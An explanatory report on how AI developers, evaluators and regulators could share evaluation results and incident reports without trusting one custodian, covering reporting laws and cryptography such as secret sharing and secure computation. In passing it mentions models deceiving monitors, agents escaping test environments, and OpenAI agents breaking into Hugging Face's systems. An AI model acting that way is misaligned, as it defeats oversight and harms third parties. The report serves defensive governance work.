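# Sharing AI Evaluation Results and Incident Reports Without a Single Custodian

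## What is shared, with whom, and what a custodian does

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models, test them for dangerous abilities before release and watch for failures afterwards. Evaluators, which may be government institutes, auditors or research groups, do similar testing on models they did not build. Both hold records that others could use. If one developer discovers a way around its own model's safeguards, the same method may well work on a competitor's model, and the competitor would want to know about it before an attacker does. Regulators also want the records, because they cannot act on failures they never learn about. But the same records can reveal trade secrets, give a plaintiff evidence, or teach an attacker the method.

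An exchange is a voluntary or legally required arrangement for organisations to share such records. Usually, one trusted central body collects and guards all the records. The alternative is to divide that body's job among several parties, so that nobody has to trust any one of them with all of it. Whether this can work depends on what the records contain and what the central body does with them.

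### Evaluation results

An evaluation result is the recorded outcome of a safety or capability test, together with the prompts, settings and transcripts needed to interpret it. The score alone is of limited use because a model that fails a chemistry test under plain questioning may pass after the tester rewrites the prompts or gives it tools, a practice called elicitation. A second evaluator therefore needs to know how the first one ran the test in order to check the finding.

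That know-how would also be useful to an attacker. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the material that the British and American government institutes might pass to their foreign counterparts. She put detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area", since leaked test tasks and elicitation methods could help someone draw out the abilities being tested for. Results can also point a competitor or a malicious group towards research it would not have thought promising. She would withhold results until the model is released, then decide case by case whether to share them. She would share testing standards and definitions of incidents by default. She acknowledges that her tiers are provisional, and they concern governments, but they show that some parts of an evaluation can be much more sensitive than others.

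*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, recommends that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report where necessary, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This gives the public some assurance without revealing the details. It also makes the third party a custodian, meaning a party that can read, alter, withhold, release or lose the records others have entrusted to it.

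### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Legal definitions are narrower, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that they differ. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near harm generally. If a model deceived its monitors and staff caught it before any damage, the database could list the event,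 California might require a report, and the EU definition would leave it out.

The reports are fairly similar. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose covers who is reporting, when the event began and when someone noticed it, which model and version were involved, who was harmed and how, and what the reporter suspects went wrong. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which audits existing report forms, also checks whether they have a field for how the reporter found the problem and whether they allow anonymity.

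Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use software tools on the way, need much longer records. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what investigators of an attack on an agent would want. The list includes:

- the full message history and the text the model produced while reasoning;
- all data the agent read and every change it wrote;
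- each tool it used, with the arguments it passed and the responses it received;
- the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that started the task;
- authentication tokens, the digital passes that let an agent into other systems.

Nearly every item in an incident report exposes someone. Tool logs show how a developer's product works inside. Messages contain users' names and private business. A description of the attack can help others repeat it until every affected developer has fixed the vulnerability, and anyone who sees an unexpired access token can use it. The field for suspected causes exposes the developer to blame because it records the developer's own mistakes. The European Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the law firm adds that it remains to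 be seen whether this will hold in practice.

Pustozerova and colleagues also describe how an attacker could break into a system because its operator has a duty to report, hoping the report will reveal confidential material. They propose separating the evidence an operator logs from the information it discloses, but don't specify which information belongs in each category. An exchange that adopts this separation can let operators keep most of their logs private.

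### Who needs what, and how fast

Other developers mostly need to know the flaw and the fix, and rarely need to know which competitor was affected. If an attack is under way, they need this information within hours. Even without an attack, it loses value quickly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months, as models and the ways companies deploy them change. Evaluators can usually wait longer, but they need more detail so that they can rerun the test or reconstruct the failure.

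Regulators need reports that include names, and the law sets deadlines for them. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety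 and security report before a model goes on the market, so the regulator receives an account of the model's risks as well as incident reports.

Elsewhere, reporting duties are limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report. Of its 105 records on serious incidents, 78 are confirmed cases where no such provision exists. Only three provisions state both a timeframe and a consequence, and two of them originate in the EU.

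Affected third parties need the least information and need it soonest. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became one in 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A victim of a break-in needs to know what got in, when, and whether the way in is still open, but has little use for details of the model's architecture. Third parties also provide information. Some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, may never show up in a developer's monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues point out that detecting these harms then depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

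An exchange that leaves records with their owners works only if the owners still have them. Signs of a coming incident are often scattered and may be gone by the time a provider notices the incident, which is why the Commission wants providers to track them continuously. EU law requires operators to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum may run out before anyone recognises an attack that an intruder planted gradually.

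### Sharing, reporting and response

These different needs call for different channels, which people often confuse. The clearest attempt to distinguish them is the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

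In the Forum's scheme, information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions. Companies, researchers and governments tell each other about threats and lessons to try to prevent incidents. Incident reporting starts only after a defined event and runs one way, typically from a company to an authority, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering while the event is still unfolding. The affected developer's staff lead it, with help from lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies where necessary.

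The Forum's main worry is that one channel will undermine another. Companies will say less in a sharing forum if their remarks can trigger a legal duty to report. Reports will be unreliable if deadlines require companies to explain an incident's causes before they have finished analyzing them. An authority that can receive reports may not have the staff to act on them.

Whether companies should have to report near misses is contentious. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better, because broad mandatory triggers would bury the serious signals. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, would make reporting mandatory for all incidents and near misses. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file, so its position serves their interests, but its point about volume is fair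 if officials must read every report by hand. However, if reporting is purely voluntary, outsiders can't tell whether a company had no near misses or just didn't report them.

The distinction between legal reporting, incident response and sharing also affects who can do without a custodian. A legal report goes to an authority that will normally read it. Responders cannot wait for several parties to agree to open a file. Sharing leaves the most room for arrangements without a custodian, because participants mostly want lessons and patterns.

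### The custodian's functions and powers

A central body does up to eight things with a report it receives. Each gives the body some power over the record, and other parties could do at least part of each.

| Function | What it involves | Powers it gives | One way to divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes in the report and acknowledges it | Withhold | The sender files with two bodies at once |
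| Store | Keeps the record available | Alter, lose | Several parties keep copies and compare them |
| Decrypt | Turns the coded record back into readable text | Read | Several holders each keep a piece of the key |
| Check | Confirms that the sender and the content are genuine | Read, withhold | One party verifies the sender, another the content |
| De-identify | Removes whatever shows who sent the report or whom it concerns | Read, alter | The sender does it before filing |
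| Analyse | Looks for patterns across many reports | Read | Each member computes on its own records and the group combines the answers |
| Warn | Alerts those at risk | Release, withhold | Any one of several parties may send the alert |
| Release | Opens a version to researchers, a court or the public | Release, withhold | Several parties must approve |

"No single custodian" can mean a change to any of these rows, and changing one may not improve the others. If a group splits the decryption key, no member can read the file alone, but whoever runs the server can still delete it. Keeping readable copies with three organisations protects against loss but gives a thief three places to steal from. Withholding is easy to overlook because an organisation that holds back a warning for a month leaks nothing. Dividing control can make withholding worse, because any two of five parties can block a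 release that needs four approvals.

When a developer uploads a report over an encrypted connection, the recipient can still read it and has all five powers over it. The encryption ensures that an eavesdropper on the network learns little of the report's content. Encrypted storage does not reduce the recipient's powers if the recipient also holds the key. It usefully protects against someone who steals the disk, but not against the custodian.

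Removing names is not enough to de-identify a report, because a rare combination of facts can still identify a company. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing free text with coarse categories, though this removes detail that an investigator might need. Publishing only totals can also reveal information. If a body publishes the count for a category once it has five reports, a competitor can file four false ones and see whether a count appears. If it does, the competitor knows that somebody else has filed at least one report. Checking senders would prevent this, but then somebody has to know who they are.

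### From a trusted third party to the 2026 agenda

The idea of a neutral body for AI incidents goes back at least to a 59-author report from 2020. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) summarised and updated that report in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, published in *Science*. They described incident sharing as a collective action problem, because a developer that discloses its failures bears the reputational damage alone and cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs. They suggested that, until regulators required sharing, developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party with a secure portal and a transparent process for collecting and anonymising reports.

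In the 2020 report, this party would work with each company under a non-disclosure agreement, and a separate organisation could run the database. Even this early version split the job a little, though the first party would still have read everything. Avin and colleagues also mentioned secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint answer while each keeps its own input hidden. They raised it for auditors verifying a developer's claims and did not apply it to incidents.

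The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among its priorities for AI security. It calls for using anonymisation, aggregation and access control to preserve privacy, so that companies can tell trusted peers or a coordinating body about incidents without exposing proprietary details of their models. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. Their disclosure statement says that several recommendations could expand the firm's market, but does not list information sharing as an example.

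A single custodian could carry out all three of those techniques, and Gekker and colleagues favour a single dedicated body in their agenda. They model it on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that already operate in finance, energy and healthcare. The privacy techniques are on their list of projects to pursue if no such body exists, or to make one easier to set up. They recognise that the sharing system would itself be a valuable target, and that a breach could leave everyone worse off than before. To address that danger, they propose access tiers, rules on use and strong security. They do not settle whether the company would anonymise a report before sending it or the central body would do so after reading it.

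## Theory: splitting control of a key among several holders

The power to read is the easiest of a custodian's five powers to divide. The sender encrypts a report, and several organisations (the key holders) each keep one piece of the key (a key share). In a k-of-n threshold scheme, any k of the n holders can open the report together, but fewer than k cannot.

Doing this with ordinary locks is hopeless. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open and no five can. They need a separate lock to defeat each possible group of five, which comes to 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Adi Shamir, then at MIT, found a way for each scientist to carry a single number. (George Blakley published a different scheme the same year.)

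### Encrypting the report once

Each holder gets a share of the key rather than of the report. The sender's software generates a random key of, say, 256 bits and encrypts the report with it once, using an ordinary cipher. The encrypted report can then be stored on any server. In Shamir's scheme, a share is about as long as the secret, so splitting an agent's logs directly could mean sending gigabytes to every holder. A share of a 256-bit key takes about 32 bytes.

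Encrypting the key again would not help, as Shamir points out, because somebody would then have to guard the second key.

A sender could split a new key for every report, but an exchange that expects many reports will probably prefer one lasting pair of keys for the whole group. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt, and the private key exists only as shares. The sender encrypts the report with a fresh key, encrypts that key with the group's public key, and attaches the result, all without contacting the holders. The drawback is that anyone who obtains k shares of the group's private key can open every report rather than just one.

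### Shamir's scheme in numbers

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. Shamir's method hides the secret as the height of a curve at x = 0 and gives each holder the height at one other point. A 3-of-5 scheme uses a parabola, so any three of the five holders can redraw it and recover the secret, but two cannot.

In this example, the secret is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so 29 becomes 12. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks two random numbers from 0 to 16. Here they are 5 and 3, which gives the curve f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x².

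| Holder | Height of the curve | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 + 12 = 29 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 + 27 = 49 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 + 20 + 48 = 75 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 + 25 + 75 = 107 | 5 |

The dealer sends out the shares and destroys the curve. Holder 4's share happens to equal the secret, but holder 4 cannot know that.

To recover the secret, three holders multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weights depend only on which holders have turned up. For holders 1, 2 and 3 they are:

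- holder 1: (0 − 2)(0 − 3) / (1 − 2)(1 − 3) = 6/2 = 3
- holder 2: (0 − 1)(0 − 3) / (2 − 1)(2 − 3) = 3/(−1) = −3
- holder 3: (0 − 1)(0 − 2) / (3 − 1)(3 − 2) = 2/2 = 1

Holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3 × 15 − 3 × 12 + 1 × 15 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. Any other three holders get the same answer. For holders 1, 4 and 5, the weights modulo 17 are 13, 4 and 1, and 13 × 15 + 4 × 7 + 1 × 5 = 228, which also leaves 7.

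A real system replaces 17 with a prime number larger than the key, or cuts the key into blocks and splits each one. The method is otherwise the same.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose holders 1 and 2 secretly pool their shares, 15 and 12. From the weights above they know that the secret equals 9 plus holder 3's share, modulo 17. They don't know holder 3's share, and every guess at the secret fits some value of it. Here are four of the 17 possibilities:

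| Guess at the secret | Curve that fits both shares | Holder 3's share would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7x + 8x² | 8 |
| 1 | 1 + 14x | 9 |
| 7 | 7 + 5x + 3x² | 15 |
| 16 | 16 + 16x² | 7 |

There is exactly one curve for each guess. The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so all 17 curves are equally likely, and the two holders know no more about the key than they did before they pooled their shares. More computing power can't help them. Most encryption, including the cipher protecting the report itself, has no such guarantee and relies on some problem being too hard to solve. An attacker may still try to break that cipher directly.

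The proof depends on details that a programmer could easily get wrong. In the row for a secret of 1, the x² coefficient is zero, so the curve is a straight line. If the dealer's software rejected zero as not random enough, the two holders could rule out 1. The proof also depends on modular arithmetic. If the dealer had sent out the raw heights 15 and 29, the holders could have worked out that the secret was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, because no other secret fits those heights with whole, non-negative coefficients.

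### Catching a dealer who cheats

Shamir's scheme assumes an honest dealer. If a dealer sends holder 2 the number 13 instead of 12, nobody notices until the group tries to open a report. Holders 1, 2 and 3 then get 4, while holders 1, 4 and 5 still get 7.

Verifiable secret sharing lets holders catch this at the start. Chor, Goldwasser, Micali and Awerbuch introduced the idea in 1985, and *Frictionless Authentication System* (2018) credits Feldman with extending Shamir's scheme this way. In Feldman's method, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient, a number that fixes the coefficient without revealing it. In the example, everyone can agree to use powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes 8⁷, 8⁵ and 8³, which are 72, 14 and 100.

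Holder 2 can now check its share of 12 by computing 8¹², which is 81. It then combines the published numbers as 72 × 14² × 100⁴, which is also 81, because the exponents add up to 7 + 5x + 3x² at x = 2. A false share of 13 would give 8¹³, which is 30, and holder 2 would complain. Since all five holders check against the same published numbers, the dealer can't give them points from different curves.

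Anyone could undo these commitments by trying all 17 powers. Real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible, but that is a weaker guarantee than Shamir's scheme provides. Cryptographers expect the cipher AES-256 to withstand quantum computers. But if a group publishes an elliptic-curve commitment to an AES-256 key, a quantum computer could attack the commitment instead, as Brandão and Peralta (2026) warn in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This risk hardly matters for a vulnerability that developers will fix within months, but a trade secret may need protection for much longer.

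### Doing without a dealer

Even an honest dealer knows the whole key and could keep a copy, so splitting a key this way still requires everybody to trust one party, if only briefly.

With distributed key generation, every holder acts as a dealer for a random number of its own. Suppose the five holders choose 4, 9, 2, 16 and 10. Each draws a random parabola starting at its number, sends one point to each of the others, and publishes commitments so the others can check the points they receive. Each holder then adds up its five points, including the one it kept for itself. The totals are shares of a new curve, which starts at 4 + 9 + 2 + 16 + 10 = 41, or 7 modulo 17. The group's private key is therefore 7, although none of the holders has computed it.

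The holders can still work out the public key by multiplying their commitments to the five starting numbers, which gives 8⁷, or 72. *Frictionless Authentication System* credits Pedersen with the first such protocol. *Thetacrypt* (2025), a paper on software for running threshold schemes, explains that they all need a setup phase to give the holders their key material. Without a dealer, that phase takes more messages and more coordination, but it avoids creating a custodian at the start.

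### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Shamir suggested that a company could split the key it uses to sign cheques across cards held by its executives. Any three executives would insert their cards into a machine, which would rebuild the key, sign the cheque and destroy the key. An attacker who had tampered with the machine could copy the key while it existed. In an exchange with one group key, a copied key would expose every report, past and future.

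Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) describes it as a solution when nobody wants to trust a single decryption device.

Continuing with the same numbers, suppose a developer wants to send the number 9, which stands for the key to its report. Its software picks a random number, here 2, and sends two values: 8² = 64, and 9 × 72² = 100 modulo 103. Someone who knew the private key could compute 64⁷ = 34 and divide 100 by 34 to get 9. Nobody knows the private key, so the holders proceed as follows:

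1. Holders 1, 2 and 3 each raise 64 to the power of their own share and get 30, 72 and 30. These are partial decryptions.
2. Whoever combines them uses the weights 3, −3 and 1 as exponents: 30³ × 72⁻³ × 30¹ = 34.
3. Dividing 100 by 34 gives 9, which opens the report.

The number 34 is useless for any other report, because the next sender will pick a different random number. The shares never leave their holders. A partial decryption doesn't reveal the message by itself, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), so the holders could send their partial decryptions straight to an approved reader and never see the report. Brandão and Peralta also allow designs that output the decrypted text in shares.

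### Refreshing the shares

An attacker may steal one share this year and another two years later. Shamir had already proposed replacing the curve with a new one that starts at the same secret, so that shares stolen from different curves can't be combined to recover it.

Adding 2x + x² to the example's curve changes the shares to 1, 3, 13, 14 and 6 but leaves the height at x = 0 unchanged, so holders 1, 2 and 3 still recover 7. A thief who combines the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3 gets 3 × 15 − 3 × 12 + 13 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17, instead of 7. The holders can make this change without a dealer by each contributing a random curve with height zero at x = 0, just as each contributed to the original key.

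Refreshing works only if the holders delete their old shares, including backups. It also doesn't stop a thief who already has three shares from the same edition, because it doesn't change the key itself. The group then needs a new key, and the thief can still read any encrypted reports they have already copied.

### Choosing k and n

A group choosing k and n must trade secrecy against availability. Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder over a year, that each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that these events are independent. A k-of-n scheme leaks if the attacker compromises at least k holders. If p is 5% and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n, the chance of a leak is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n.

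In a 3-of-5 scheme where each holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the probability that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The probability for exactly four is 0.003%, and for all five it is close to zero, so the probability that at least three are compromised is about 0.12%.

Availability also depends on the threshold k. If b of the n holders are missing or refuse to help, the remaining n − b can open the report only if n − b is at least k. The smallest group that can block everyone else therefore has n − k + 1 members. *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017) gives the same formula for election trustees who share the key to the ballots.

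| Scheme | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody can open the report | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holder | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2 |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 1 |

The two risks are equal when n = 2k − 1, the design Shamir recommended for guarding keys. With five holders, raising or lowering k from three reduces one risk and increases the other. Requiring every trustee gives the most secrecy, and *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* calls it the most secure option, but the paper also warns that one uncooperative trustee is then enough to lose the key. An exchange that has to warn people within hours could hardly accept the 22.6% chance of failure that comes with requiring all five holders.

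If any k of the n holders can open a report, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so with five holders, raising k to make leaks harder also makes obstruction easier. Making both harder requires more holders, which means more organisations to vet and coordinate.

The table covers a single year, and the risk grows much larger over time if the holders don't refresh their shares. With a 5% annual risk, an attacker has a 40% chance of compromising any given holder at some point in ten years. The chance of collecting three shares out of five is then 32%, hardly better than the 40% for a single holder. If the holders refresh their shares every year, and remove any intruder when they do, the ten-year risk is about 1.2%. In this calculation, most of the benefit of splitting the key comes from refreshing the shares.

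The blocking formula also assumes that one misbehaving holder can't halt the operation, but in some protocols one can. Brandão and Peralta want proof that a scheme keeps its key secret from holders who break the rules, but if availability isn't critical, they accept "security with abort", where a cheating holder can still halt the operation. Availability is critical for an exchange that sends warnings. A 3-of-5 scheme of this type could stall whenever a saboteur takes part, even though the table gives a blocking group of three. Some designs can identify the cheating holder so that the others can exclude it and try again. Paul Gerhart of TU Wien presents one for digital signatures in an abstract for NIST's *TCPT2*, a set of talks held in July 2026. He argues that without such a feature, a single misbehaving signer can stall the process indefinitely.

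### When the holders fail together

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. In practice, five organisations may run the same software or rent servers from the same cloud company. Three of them may also share a reason to keep a particular report closed, so the choice of holders matters as much as their number.

A common-cause failure is one event that compromises all the holders at once. If it has a 1% chance of happening each year, the yearly risk of a leak in the 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.12% to about 1.1% (1% plus 0.12% of the remaining 99%). That is nearly a tenfold increase, and the common cause accounts for about nine tenths of the new risk.

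Adding holders barely reduces the total risk. A 5-of-9 scheme cuts the independent part from 0.12% to 0.003%, but the total only falls from 1.1% to 1.0%. If the original five holders instead reduce the common-cause risk from 1% to 0.1%, for example by using different software and hosting, the total falls to 0.22%. The 1% is an assumption that nobody has measured for an AI exchange. Still, common causes would remain the main risk in a 3-of-5 scheme unless their probability were below about one in a thousand per year.

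A sudden outage that takes all the holders offline makes the key unavailable. If every holder runs the same protocol, a flaw in it can affect them all, however different the organisations are. Outside scrutiny of the protocols is the best protection against such flaws.

### Where standardisation stands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world's cryptography follows, has no finished standard for threshold decryption. It published an overview of threshold schemes in March 2019, a roadmap in 2020 and draft notes on one family of signatures in 2022. Brandão and Peralta's call for submissions, released in January 2026, invites teams to submit specifications, open-source code and performance tests, which NIST will publish for experts to examine. NIST aims to build up reference material that can inform later recommendations.

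Teams must first present a preview of their plans. A lapse in US government funding delayed the first round until 2026, according to *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* (Regenscheid, 2025). By mid-October 2026, NIST had received 60 previews over three rounds. Forty list digital signatures among their categories, and only seven list public-key encryption, which an exchange would need for opening reports. Two of those seven describe plans to split the decryption step of schemes in NIST's own standards programme.

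NIST originally asked for complete packages by 19 October 2026 and expected to publish a first report around 2027. It has since said it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks. An exchange that adopts threshold decryption before then can use existing methods, but will have to judge them without a NIST standard.

An exchange will also have to consider quantum computers. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its current quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption by 2035, and that this will eventually include threshold versions used on their own. The newer methods are less settled. One of the July talks presented TALUS, a way of splitting the key for a quantum-resistant signature. According to an editor's note from NIST, its developers revised their slides in September because other work had described an attack that could recover the key in an earlier version.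 TALUS signs messages and doesn't decrypt them, and public review is meant to find such flaws. But an exchange that had adopted the early version would have had a weakness that bypassed all five holders, however careful they were.

### What splitting cannot do

Splitting a key does not check whether a report is true. Verifiable sharing proves only that the shares of the key are consistent with each other. Splitting also makes checking harder in one respect, because the holders must decide whether to open a report that none of them has read. If a competitor files a false report, the holders may discover this only after decrypting it, and perhaps after sending out a warning.

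The holders also cannot protect the text once somebody has decrypted it. An approved reader can copy it, forward it or have it stolen, and refreshing the key shares afterwards won't make the decrypted copies unreadable. That reader is now a custodian of the copy. If a regulator receives every report in full as soon as it arrives, splitting the key among five holders protects the reports on the server, but the regulator's copies are as exposed as they would be with a single custodian.

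## Theory: getting a joint answer without pooling the records

With a split key, somebody still reads the report, but many questions about incidents can be answered without anyone reading a report. A regulator may only want to know how often agents broke out of their test environments last quarter. A developer under attack may only want to know whether a competitor has seen the same attack. Some cryptographic methods let the parties answer such questions while every record stays with its owner. Other tools, including special hardware, let two parties use each other's secrets without seeing them, or prove that nobody has changed a record.

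### Adding numbers that nobody shows

*Secure Multiparty Computation (MPC)* (Lindell, 2020) traces the field to the 1980s, when Yao introduced it for two parties and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson for larger groups. Cryptographers compare an MPC protocol with an imaginary trusted party who collects every input, works out the answer, returns it and forgets everything else. The protocol is secure if a cheating participant can do no more harm than they could if the trusted party ran the computation. It therefore does not protect information that the answer itself reveals.

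Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 0 and 11 incidents last year and want to learn only the total. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it modulo 100, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 37 | 52 | 15 | 104, or 4 |
| B splits 0 | 61 | 8 | 31 | 100, or 0 |
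| C splits 11 | 20 | 74 | 17 | 111, or 11 |
| Each adds the pieces it holds | 118, or 18 | 134, or 34 | 63 | |

They announce 18, 34 and 63, which add up to 115, or 15 modulo 100. B has seen the 52 that A sent, but A was equally likely to send 52 whether it had no incidents or forty. The modulus only has to be larger than any total the group could reach.

Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed a closely related method for banks. Regulators had lacked industry-wide figures on debt and risk before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and banks regarded their own figures as trade secrets. Each pair of banks exchanges random numbers. Each bank then adds the numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts the numbers it sent and publishes the result. The random numbers cancel when the group adds up the results. The method needs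 so little computation that Abbe, Khandani and Lo expect it to run extremely fast even with several thousand participants.

Their proof assumes that everyone follows the rules. If C waits until A and B have announced 18 and 34, it can add its own 63 and learn that the total is 15. It can then announce 53, and the others will calculate a total of 5. The group can prevent this by making everyone publish a commitment to its number before anyone announces one, but C can still refuse to announce anything. With additive shares, the others can't calculate the total if even one member withholds its number.

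The curves from Shamir's scheme solve that problem. Each developer splits its number among five servers run by different organisations, and each server adds up the points it receives. The results lie on a new curve that starts at the total, so any three servers can recover the total, while the points held by any two reveal nothing. Multiplication is harder because the product of two parabolas is a fourth-degree curve, which takes all five points to determine. The servers must therefore exchange extra messages after each multiplication to get back to a parabola. Any calculation can be broken down into additions and multiplications, so in principle the servers can compute anything, although the work required rises steeply for complicated questions.

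Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, can also produce the total. SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), a system built at MIT, uses it to add up companies' figures on cyber losses. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, each company then uses its own key to help decrypt only the result. One central body still collects the encrypted data, so it could lose or withhold it.

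None of these methods checks whether C really had 11 incidents. Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need inspections and penalties, but argue that banks would have little reason to lie once their figures were private. This argument is less convincing for AI developers, because a high total might lead to new regulation that applies to all of them, and nobody could trace a false zero from the total alone.

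### What the total gives away

C knows its own figure, so it subtracts 11 from 15 and learns that A and B had 4 incidents between them. It can't tell whether they had 4 and 0, 2 and 2 or some other combination. But if C also knows that B released no products last year, it can make a good guess. If the total had been 11, C would have known that neither A nor B had any incidents.

A and B can work together to subtract their combined 4 from the total of 15 and get C's exact figure. A better protocol would not prevent this, because the total itself reveals C's figure to anyone who knows the other two. In a group of ten, nine members would have to combine their figures to learn the tenth member's, and any eight would learn only the sum for the remaining two.

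Publishing more totals can reveal more about each developer. If a fourth developer joins and the group recounts the same year, a rise in the total from 15 to 17 shows that the newcomer had 2. Breaking the totals down by type of incident produces many small numbers that can be subtracted in the same way. In the 2024 MIT thesis *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty used linear programming, a method for finding which values fit a set of constraints, to show that SCRAM's joint totals revealed sensitive information about individual firms.

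The group could ask a vaguer question, such as whether the total is above ten. C learns nothing from the "yes", since its own 11 incidents already put the total above ten. A learns that the other two had at least seven between them. This leaks less, but the group also learns less about how common incidents are.

### What noise would cost

Differential privacy adds random noise to a published answer so that nobody can tell much about any one record. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where the group chooses ε. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 0.1 it is about 1.1. Smaller values of ε give more privacy but need more noise.

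The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. *Differential Privacy* (2014) gives its scale as c/ε, where c is the most that one change to the data can move the answer. The average size of the error equals the scale. One record moves a count by at most 1, so the scale for a count is 1/ε. *Differential Privacy in Privacy-Preserving Big Data and Learning* (2021) gives the example of a true answer of 3 published with noise of scale 10.

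The amount of noise the three developers need depends on what they want to hide. A little noise is enough to hide whether a particular incident happened, but hiding a developer's whole figure takes much more, because that figure could be anything up to an agreed maximum, here taken as 20.

| What the noise hides | ε | Average error | Where the published total would fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
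| One incident | 1 | 1 | 12 to 18 |
| One incident | 0.1 | 10 | −15 to 45 |
| One developer's figure | 1 | 20 | −45 to 75 |
| One developer's figure | 0.1 | 200 | −584 to 614 |

Only the top row gives a useful statistic, and it doesn't protect what the developers care about, because C would still learn that the others had roughly 4 incidents between them. To hide a developer's figure properly, the group has to add so much noise that the published total is almost useless as an estimate of the true one. With a thousand developers averaging five incidents each, the noise in the third row would change the total of 5,000 by about 0.4% on average. But AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so their totals will be either revealing or very inaccurate.

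Publishing more often weakens the protection. If the group publishes a total every month at ε = 1, the guarantee for a developer that contributes all year is only ε = 12. At that level, the developer's data could change the probability of a given set of published totals by a factor of up to e¹², or more than 160,000.

Somebody also has to add the noise. In the standard version, as *DP-Cryptography* (2020) describes it, this is a trusted curator who knows the true answer, which is the kind of custodian the developers wanted to avoid. They can instead generate the noise jointly inside the secure computation, so that nobody knows how much was added. Or each developer can add noise to its own figure before contributing it, but this makes the total less accurate.

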